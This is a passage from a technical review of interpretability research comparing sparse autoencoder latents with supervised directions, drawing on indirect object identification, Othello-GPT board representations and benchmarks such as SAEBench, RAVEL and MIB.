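In indirect object identification (IOI), researchers can compare the standard list of attributes with alternatives. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes "a crucial modeling decision" and tried several. One alternative couples each name with the order, so that "Mary as the indirect object, named first" and "Mary as the indirect object, named second" have separate vectors:

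$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + v_{(\text{IO},\,\text{Pos})} + v_{(\text{S},\,\text{Pos})}$$

This dictionary has about twice as many vectors as the original and can reproduce it exactly if each coupled vector equals the vector for the name plus half the vector for the order. It can also represent effects that the original can't, such as a name whose contribution changes with its place in the sentence. But it gave nearly the same reconstructions, which is evidence that the names and the order make separate contributions that are added together.

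Another alternative has attributes for the first, second and third name in the sentence, and it approximated the model badly. Simple algebra gives a likely reason. Let $f$, $g$ and $h$ be the vectors for the three places. If Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, the two orders give

$$\text{ABB: } f_{\text{Mary}} + g_{\text{John}} + h_{\text{John}} \qquad \text{BAB: } f_{\text{John}} + g_{\text{Mary}} + h_{\text{John}}$$

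The difference between them is $(f_{\text{Mary}} - g_{\text{Mary}}) - (f_{\text{John}} - g_{\text{John}})$. Making John the indirect object and Mary the subject reverses its sign, so an effect of order that is the same for all names must be zero. This list therefore can't represent the position signal, which affects the name mover heads more than the token signal does.

So the choice of variables for IOI is partly testable. The model's activations rule out the list of three places, but not the original list or the coupled one.

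### How far a test can stay neutral

An SAE can divide up the names in any way and still pass the editing test for IOI, as long as editing its latents turns Mary into Mike. But if the test limits how many latents can be edited, the result depends on which variables the SAE has learned. In the coupled dictionary, changing the indirect object replaces one vector, while changing the order of the names replaces both, and so the whole reconstruction. If only one latent could be removed and one added, an SAE that had learned the coupled variables would do badly at editing the order, although its reconstructions would be nearly as good as the supervised ones. Makelov and colleagues could partly detect such an SAE, because they also scored latents against combinations of a name and its position.

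Board reconstruction has a similar limit. Any combination of high-precision latents can contribute, but only by predicting which discs are on which squares.

### Variables that a model may not use

Othello-GPT probably has at least one readable variable that it doesn't use. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that could detect illegal moves and identify the kind of violation, such as a move that would be legal only for the other player. But the model was trained only on legal games, so it had no opportunity to learn a use for an "illegal move" variable. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the probes' directions affect the model's predictions.

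A model's behaviour can reveal whether it relies on the board as a whole. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) base two tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which implies that for any two different states, some continuation is legal from only one of them. The compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes openings that lead to different boards and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that separate them.

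These tests can expose problems that probes miss. In a model trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan, a linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% accuracy. But the model's compression score was only 0.10 out of 1, meaning that it usually failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

The original Othello-GPT, trained on random games, did well on both tests. It also kept playing almost perfectly when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal moves. The version trained on championship games failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and its games broke down as soon as the researchers replaced moves. These results support using the board as a target for SAEs on the original model, but not on the championship model. They don't favour single squares over other ways of dividing the board, because the imaginary model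 with pairs of squares would also pass.

A second paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), gives less support to the idea that the board is the model's own variable. To study how Othello models generalise to new tasks, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a small sample of games, and compared its predictions on other games. A model that generalises by board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and should often make different predictions for two that don't. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for games with the same board and 0.62 for games with different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

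The trained models seemed to generalise based partly on which moves were legal. They were more likely to make the same prediction for two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

This evidence counts against using single squares as the standard, but there are two reasons for caution. The models' top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original Othello-GPT, so they may have tracked the board less accurately. Also, the original model can't be working only with sets of legal moves. Changing one disc affects the legal moves differently on different boards, yet when Nanda and colleagues added the same vector for that disc, the model's predictions nearly always matched the legal moves on the edited board.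 Later layers must be combining information about that disc with information about the others.

### A bag of local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the model computes the board and the legal moves. They found a neuron in an early layer that shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the last move was to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. A neuron in the previous layer suppresses this rule if B4 is empty. The rule applies only to this part of the board. It is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, but later layers correct the mistake.

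Lin and colleagues conclude that the model probably computes the board with many independent rules like this one, though they can't exclude a single compact algorithm. Commenters questioned how different the two are. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like many unrelated local checks if the checks all ran at once. Another noted that a transformer finishes computing the board only in its later layers, so it can't use the finished board from the previous move when it computes the next one. An exact step-by-step calculation could need up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. Local rules may therefore be close to the best that this kind of network can do.

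For SAEs, the variables an algorithm reads and writes matter more than its form. The early rule reads whether particular squares are occupied and changes the owners of particular squares. This supports treating single squares as units, even though the rule changes three of them together.

In the later layers, some neurons instead detect patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For example, an opponent's disc on G2 and the player's own disc on G3 make G1 legal. There are 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for the same move with an F1 score above 0.99. In three of the middle and late layers, these neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. Deleting pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, counting from zero, lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and barely affected other moves. According to Cao and colleagues,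 Singh and colleagues later fitted a decision tree to each neuron and found that neurons for the trapping rule were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

Latents of this kind add almost nothing to the board scores. Suppose a latent is active when G1 is legal, either because of discs on G2 and G3 or because of discs on F1 and E1. When it is active, we can be certain only that G1 is empty, and the scores exclude empty squares. The latent would add nothing to board reconstruction and little to coverage, although it would correspond to a variable that affects the model's predictions. The heuristics account therefore supports using single squares as a standard for the earlier layers, but implies that they are an incomplete standard for the later ones.

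### Square and owner

The standard probes treat "D4 is mine" and "D4 is yours" as unrelated directions, and likewise "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have common components. Their probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state (mine, yours or empty). A linear map turns the activation into a matrix $B$, and the score for a square and a state is

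$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and only two per state, this probe was about 99% accurate. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for ordinary linear probes. Multiplying out its parameters gives one direction for every combination of square and state. With 64 numbers per square, these directions were almost identical to those of separately trained linear probes, but a probe that large can store the linear probes' directions in another form. The similarity was still high with 56 numbers per square, which is too few to do this.

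Lee and colleagues also tested whether any compact description would work as well. They used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the most important dimensions of a matrix, to compress the ordinary probes to the same number of parameters as the new probe, and accuracy fell to 85%. This comparison may favor the new probe because they trained it for accuracy at its final size but compressed the ordinary probes only after training. The difference is also smaller when measured in dimensions, since the new probe uses 104 dimensions of the activation (52 × 2) and the compressed probes reached 99% accuracy with 120.

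The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence of common structure. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to that square's neighbours on the board. How far apart two squares were in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% in a control with artificial activations built from random vectors for each square and state.

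"D4 is mine" still has a single direction in activation space, so an SAE could represent it with one latent. But the model may represent "is D4 occupied?" and "whose disc is it?" separately. Among the vectors for the three states, the main difference is between empty and occupied, and the second is between mine and yours. This is weak evidence by itself, because any three points fit in two dimensions, but Lin and colleagues also found a separate circuit that computes whether a square is occupied. A perfect latent for "D4 is occupied" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.5 for "D4 is mine", giving an F1 score of 0.67. It would add nothing to board reconstruction, which requires a precision of 0.95.

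Lee and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's moves with almost no errors using ordinary probes, the new probe, and a variant with separate vectors for rows and columns. Because all three worked, the edits couldn't establish that the model builds its board out of square and state vectors, and the researchers do not claim that it does.

### One board for two games

If single-square directions are real units of the model, they should remain useful when the rules change. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant of it. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards.

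The researchers trained a set of linear probes for each game and used the vectors from one game to edit the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using that game's own vectors. It worked even for the game with disappearing discs, where the two games' vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the move tokens. The similarity between the two sets of vectors was then only 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors.

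This is the most direct support for single squares as the standard, since a model with two sets of rules uses nearly interchangeable square directions for both. But Chawla and colleagues edited all eight layers at once and did not fully optimise the strength of the edits, so overly strong edits could have hidden differences between the games. They also cite *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* as evidence that models with different architectures and training setups represent the board. This makes the representation less likely to be an accident of one model, but does not show how each model divides the board.

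The mixed models also had an important variable that no list of squares includes. When a sequence of moves was legal in both standard Othello and the game with fewer flips, the MLP in layer 4 produced a signal about the squares whose states differed between the games. The signal averaged 2.16 on those squares and about zero on the others, and an attention head in layer 5 passed it on. By changing the activity of this circuit, Chawla and colleagues could choose which rules the model followed. Standard Othello normally received 48% of the probability on moves that were legal in only one of the games, and they could raise this to 68% or lower it to 1%. A latent for this conflict would not raise an SAE's board scores, however important it was to the model.

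The directions for empty squares were nearly identical in these two games, while the directions for "mine" and "yours" differed most on squares whose state was often different between the games. This also fits the idea that the model represents occupancy separately from ownership.

### Evidence that would settle a case

A missing latent is a failure only if the model uses the variable after the layer where researchers trained the SAE. Most of the Othello edits can't establish this. Li and colleagues edited five successive layers, while Lee and colleagues and Chawla and colleagues edited every layer. Such edits could succeed even if the squares mattered only in the early layers. One commenter on the early Othello experiment reported that the board directions affected the model's predictions mostly in the middle layers, although probes became more accurate with depth. A better test would edit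 a square only at the SAE's layer. If the model's moves didn't change, a missing latent for that square would not be a failure at that layer.

If the moves did change, the next step would be to compare variables that predict different results. A disc on E6 can affect several possible moves. If the later layers use single squares, changing E6 should correctly change all of those moves, whereas if they use patterns, changing a pattern latent should affect only one. In the imaginary model that encodes pairs of squares, adding the probe's vector for "D3 is mine" would strengthen all three pair states that include it, and so give contradictory information about the neighbouring square. The model should then make mistakes on moves that depend on that neighbour. The very low error rates after edits to real Othello models are evidence against this kind of coding, at least in the layers where the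 edits have their effect.

Researchers could also test whether the SAE has lost information that the model needs. They would replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, then add back only the part of the error that lies along the supervised direction. If this restored the model's predictions, and adding back an equally large part of the error in another direction did not, the SAE would have lost such information. The early Othello experiment did not replace activations with reconstructions. The loss recovered metric measures only the total damage, so it does not show which variables caused it.

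The strongest evidence that SAEs miss a variable the model uses concerns the subject name in the queries of GPT-2 Small's head L10H0. Removing this information changes the logit difference, so the model uses it there, but standard SAEs learned latents for very few of the names. For most squares on the Othello board, nobody has yet shown both that the SAE lacks the variable and that the model still uses it at that layer.

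## Does the gap between SAEs and supervised directions appear in larger models and other tasks?

Makelov and colleagues could build their supervised dictionary only because Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit by hand. Makelov and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on the activations of individual heads. Neither the hand tracing nor the separate training is practical for a large model and an unfamiliar task. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for the right locations in the model and found a way to use existing SAEs.

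### Finding the attributes without a known circuit

To find where a model represents an attribute, Venhoff and colleagues start with pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used, would take a separate run for every connection from an earlier head to a later one, so Venhoff and colleagues estimate the change in the logit difference from gradients:

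$$\Delta L \approx (e_2 - e_1) \cdot \frac{\nabla L_1 + \nabla L_2}{2}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the earlier head's outputs on the two prompts. The gradients $\nabla L_1$ and $\nabla L_2$ give the rate at which the logit difference changes with that output, as the later head receives it. Suppose one entry of the output rises from 2 to 5, and the logit difference falls by 0.1 per unit on the first prompt and by 0.3 on the second. The average gradient for that entry is −0.2, so the estimated change in the logit difference is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6.

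They average the estimates over 250 pairs and keep the connections with the largest effects, up to 300 in small models and 1,600 in a larger one. They group connections that raise the logit difference separately from those that lower it, since the effects of editing both together would partly cancel out. Because the estimates are rough, they then check each group with mean ablation and drop those with little effect. They compute supervised vectors at the remaining locations by least squares from 10,000 prompts.

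The SAEs come from public collections and were trained on the residual stream, not on the outputs of single heads. An SAE that reconstructs the residual stream well should have latents for any important vector that a head adds to it. To reconstruct one head's output $h$, Venhoff and colleagues take the latents that are active on the residual stream and compute the dot product of each decoder vector with $h$. They keep the latents whose dot product is at least the average and choose the strengths that best fit $h$. For example, if $h$ is (2, 1) and the active latents have decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the dot products are 2, 1 and −2, which average about 0.33. They keep the first two latents, which reconstruct $h$ exactly with strengths of 2 and 1.

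With this shortcut, if two heads write vectors that cancel, the residual stream contains neither, so the SAE isn't trained to reconstruct them. A low score is therefore evidence of a problem with the SAE or the shortcut, but doesn't show which.

### Names in three models

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the supervised vectors scored above 0.95 for sufficiency and necessity, and edits made with them succeeded more than 90% of the time in every group of locations. Venhoff and colleagues used only ten names, but they tested the vectors on a sentence template they hadn't used to build them.

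Venhoff and colleagues compared SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. For the subject and the order, even 16 edits did not significantly change the model's predictions. This agrees with the earlier, weaker results for full-distribution SAEs, and they take the agreement as support for their method. The support is fairly weak, since a bad shortcut would also make the SAEs fail.

Edit accuracy revealed little about the subject in the earlier tests, but at the locations that Venhoff and colleagues found, a correct edit of the subject changes the prediction, often to a generic word such as "the". The supervised vectors reproduced this effect, but the SAEs did not.

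They also designed an induction task, in which the model has to continue a repeated pattern. The prompt contains a sequence of tokens followed by a list such as "Mary, John, Mary, John". The same sequence then appears again, followed by "Mary, John", and the model should predict "Mary" next. The attributes are the two names and the order of the list. The task works in many language models, so they could run it on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters.

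In all three models, the supervised vectors scored above 0.9 for sufficiency and necessity, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. The SAEs did worse on every measure. Extra edits helped mainly when changing the name that was the correct answer. In Gemma-2-2B, 16 edits raised the success rate from 0% to between 40% and 50%. An SAE with about 65,000 latents needed fewer edits than one with 16,000. With two edits, the larger SAE succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with around 5% for the smaller one.

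### Separating a city's country from its continent

Names and their order are easy to label but not very interesting as knowledge. The RAVEL benchmark (Huang et al., 2024) instead uses facts about real entities. For example, it tests whether researchers can make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while the model still says that Paris is in Europe.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran an early version of this test on four public SAEs. They replaced some components of the activation at the city's name with their values from another city, using a mask trained with labels to select which ones. The components were latents for the SAEs and single entries of the activation, which the paper calls neurons, for the baseline.

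The supervised method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation space. It replaces some of the rotated coordinates and adjusts the rotation until the model gives the desired answers. DAS is therefore trained directly on whether its edits succeed, unlike a linear probe or an average. It can also use many directions for one variable.

The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the other fact. At layers 1 and 5, DAS scored between 94 and 96 out of 100, and neurons between 71 and 73. The best SAE, a TopK design from OpenAI, scored between 70 and 73, while the other three SAEs scored between 39 and 64.

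The neurons were a weak baseline because they did not separate country from continent well. To change the country at layer 1, the mask replaced 89% of the neurons. The model then gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the old continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask replaced 12% of the neurons. The model then kept the country 97% of the time but gave the right new continent only 48% of the time. Some of these successes must be pairs of cities on the same continent, where the right answer is the same before and after the edit. The mask seems to have copied almost everything in the first case and almost nothing in the second. The OpenAI SAE had nearly the same pattern, so it did not separate the two facts well either.

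But the ceiling set by DAS may be too high. GPT-2 Small gave both facts correctly for only 40 cities with single-token names, and Chaudhary and Geiger split the data by pairs of cities, so the test pairs contained cities from the training pairs. At layer 1, DAS used about three-quarters of the rotated coordinates to change the country. With that many coordinates, it could have learned something about these particular cities instead of a general representation of countries.

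In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version on Gemma-2-2B with up to 500 entities, including Nobel laureates with their field, gender and country of birth. A supervised method based on DAS scored 0.87 out of 1. In his later audit, Chanin reports 0.706 for an SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection. An edit that changed nothing would score around 0.5, so the SAE's improvement over that baseline was a little over half the supervised method's. The supervised method had more trainable parameters and made ten passes through the data instead of two, but the SAE's mask also used labels.

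The gap is much larger than the noise. Chanin scored the same SAE five times and estimated that a difference as small as 0.004 was reliable. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes SAEs trained on whitened activations from the same layer. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which should reduce the advantage of variables with long vectors. These SAEs averaged 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across training runs, which leaves most of the gap in place. They also differ from the Gemma Scope SAE in other ways, so the small improvement can't be attributed to whitening.

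Poor reconstruction doesn't seem to explain the gap either. When Karvonen and colleagues added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each edit, the SAEBench score often fell by about 0.02. A likely reason is that the error still contains information about the original city.

### Larger models and a stronger baseline

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of editing methods. It tests whether replacing selected components of an activation changes a model's output as a proposed variable predicts. It uses Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with public SAEs for both.

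Besides facts about cities, they studied multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The variable is the position of the right answer in the list of choices. To separate the position from the answer letter, they used pairs of questions that differ in both the position and the letters. If an edit changes only the position, the model should choose the letter at the new position in the original question.

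The table gives accuracy in percent at each method's best layer. "Whole vector" means replacing the entire activation.

| Model and variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 85 | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Gemma, country | 67 | 65 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemma, language | 70 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Gemma, answer position | 93 | 84 | 65 | 77 |
| Llama, continent | 83 | 80 | 72 | 62 |
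| Llama, country | 64 | 59 | 57 | 53 |
| Llama, language | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Llama, answer position | 91 | 73 | 65 | 68 |

DAS did best in every row. SAE latents were about as good as neurons for two of Gemma's variables and worse for the rest. For the answer position, the latents did worse than replacing the whole vector, although this comparison favors whole-vector replacement by using its best layer. Averaged over layers, the latents scored 51% for Gemma and whole-vector replacement scored 44%.

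In Gemma, the SAE latents did beat DAS on one variable, whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, by 44% to 35%. But Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma results for this variable to be at chance, and suggest that the model may not have such a variable. In Llama, which showed faint signs of one, DAS led by 65% to 55%.

MIB also includes indirect object identification, but the published comparison for that task has no SAEs. The comparison measures how far the language model's logit difference is from the value a simple causal model predicts. For the position signal in GPT-2 Small, the supervised directions found by DAS were barely better than neurons, with a mean squared error of 2.20 compared with 2.22. For the token signal, the errors were 2.08 for DAS and 2.35 for neurons.

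These tests don't account for how few latents an SAE needs, which is one of the main attractions of SAEs. The mask can select any number of neurons, and a large enough set can carry almost any variable. In the GPT-2 experiment, the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons' accuracy by replacing 1.5% of its latents, whereas the neuron mask replaced 89% of the activation. A researcher who wants to interpret the selected components might reasonably prefer the latents at the same accuracy.

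The best supervised results have also improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains on MIB's variables from methods that use nonlinear functions. Some of the variables may therefore have a form that neither DAS nor a standard SAE's decoder can express. But a flexible nonlinear method may also construct a variable that the model doesn't have, as a nonlinear probe can.

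### Detecting a concept with one latent

SAEs compare better with neurons when the test is to detect a concept using only a few units. In sparse probing, researchers choose the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept. They then train a logistic regression on those latents alone. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks about properties such as the language of a text, the sentiment of a review and the profession of the person in a biography.

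On Gemma-2-2B, a single entry of the residual stream reached an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs tested did significantly better. Chanin reports 0.722 for the best single latent of the Gemma Scope SAE and 0.852 for five latents. The gain from adding four latents is what one would expect if SAEs divide these concepts among several latents, as they do with pieces on a chessboard.

An ordinary probe on the whole activation is a stronger baseline. Karvonen and colleagues report 94% accuracy for such a probe on the same kind of tasks in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B is a different, smaller model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

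*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on a much wider range of data sets, and Chanin cites it among works that cast doubt on SAEs relative to supervised baselines. The 113-task test in SAEBench is based on it. On that test, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five, while the SAEs trained on whitened activations scored 0.765 and 0.810. Using five latents instead of one helped much less here than on the 35 tasks, so how widely a concept is spread over latents depends on the concept.

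Spelling provides cleaner labels, since the first letter of a word is never in doubt. Karvonen and colleagues used it to measure absorption against a supervised direction. They train a probe for each letter, find the main latents for that letter, and then check words that the probe classifies correctly. If the main latents supply too little of the probe's direction and other latents make up for it, the absorption score for that word is

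$$\frac{\text{contribution of the other latents}}{\text{contribution of the other latents} + \text{contribution of the main latents}}$$

If the latent for "starts with S" contributes 1 along the probe's direction and a latent for one particular word contributes 3, the score is 0.75.

The gap between probes and latents also appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied an SAE to a network for particle physics. A linear probe predicted whether the estimate of a neutrino's direction would be inaccurate, with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the paper's validation criteria for this variable. The probe could combine all 256 entries of the activation, so the result doesn't show whether a group of latents would have done as well.

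### Steering towards a concept

Researchers disagree more about steering, which means changing activations to make a model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) concludes that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same ratings on a larger chat model, Gemma-2-9b-it, with labelled text from online forums, and concludes that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

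This is the clearest recent claim in the SAEs' favour, but it concerns steering rather than recovering a variable. For one of the AxBench ratings, a language model scores how clearly the concept appears in the text, from 0 to 2. A vector that mixes golf with sport in general could get a high rating for golf, but it would do badly in a test that required the model's other answers about sport to stay the same. So winning or losing at steering doesn't establish whether an SAE has a latent that matches the concept.

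### Labels and correlations in ordinary text

In a scripted task, researchers choose the names independently and know that the model needs them. With ordinary text, they can't set the labels independently or be sure that the model needs them. A biography's profession label, for example, may be predictable from a few words. When Karvonen and colleagues probed a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, the probe was 84% accurate, compared with 94% on the trained model. Most of what the probe detects is therefore available without any learned computation, so a missing latent for "nurse" is weaker evidence that an SAE has failed than a missing latent for a disc on the Othello board.

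A label may also combine several of the model's variables. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent with separate variables for capital and lowercase L. No single latent would then match the label well, so he included such combinations in his synthetic tests.

Correlated concepts cause a further problem, because a probe can learn the wrong one. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test by selecting biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A probe trained on them learns gender as well as profession. They then delete the latents most closely tied to gender and test the probe on a balanced set:

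$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

The score is the fraction of the gap between the probe's original accuracy and the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession that deleting the latents closes. If deletion raises the probe's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66, and the probe trained on profession reaches 0.90, the score is 0.2. The Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.17 with 10 latents deleted and 0.35 with 500. These low scores may not mean that the SAE seriously failed to isolate gender, because this is one of the two deletion metrics that Chanin found unreliable. Even with 10 latents deleted, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs he followed.

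The effect of dictionary size also changes when SAEs are trained on general text. Venhoff and colleagues found that wider SAEs were usually better at editing names. In SAEBench, absorption again got worse with width, and Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs also got worse at removing gender from the probe. The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which generally improved at removing such correlations and lost only a little on absorption. Perhaps a wide SAE has room to separately represent a specific, fairly rare variable such as a name, but tends to split a broad one such as gender. The best width for recovering a known variable may therefore differ between variables in the same model.
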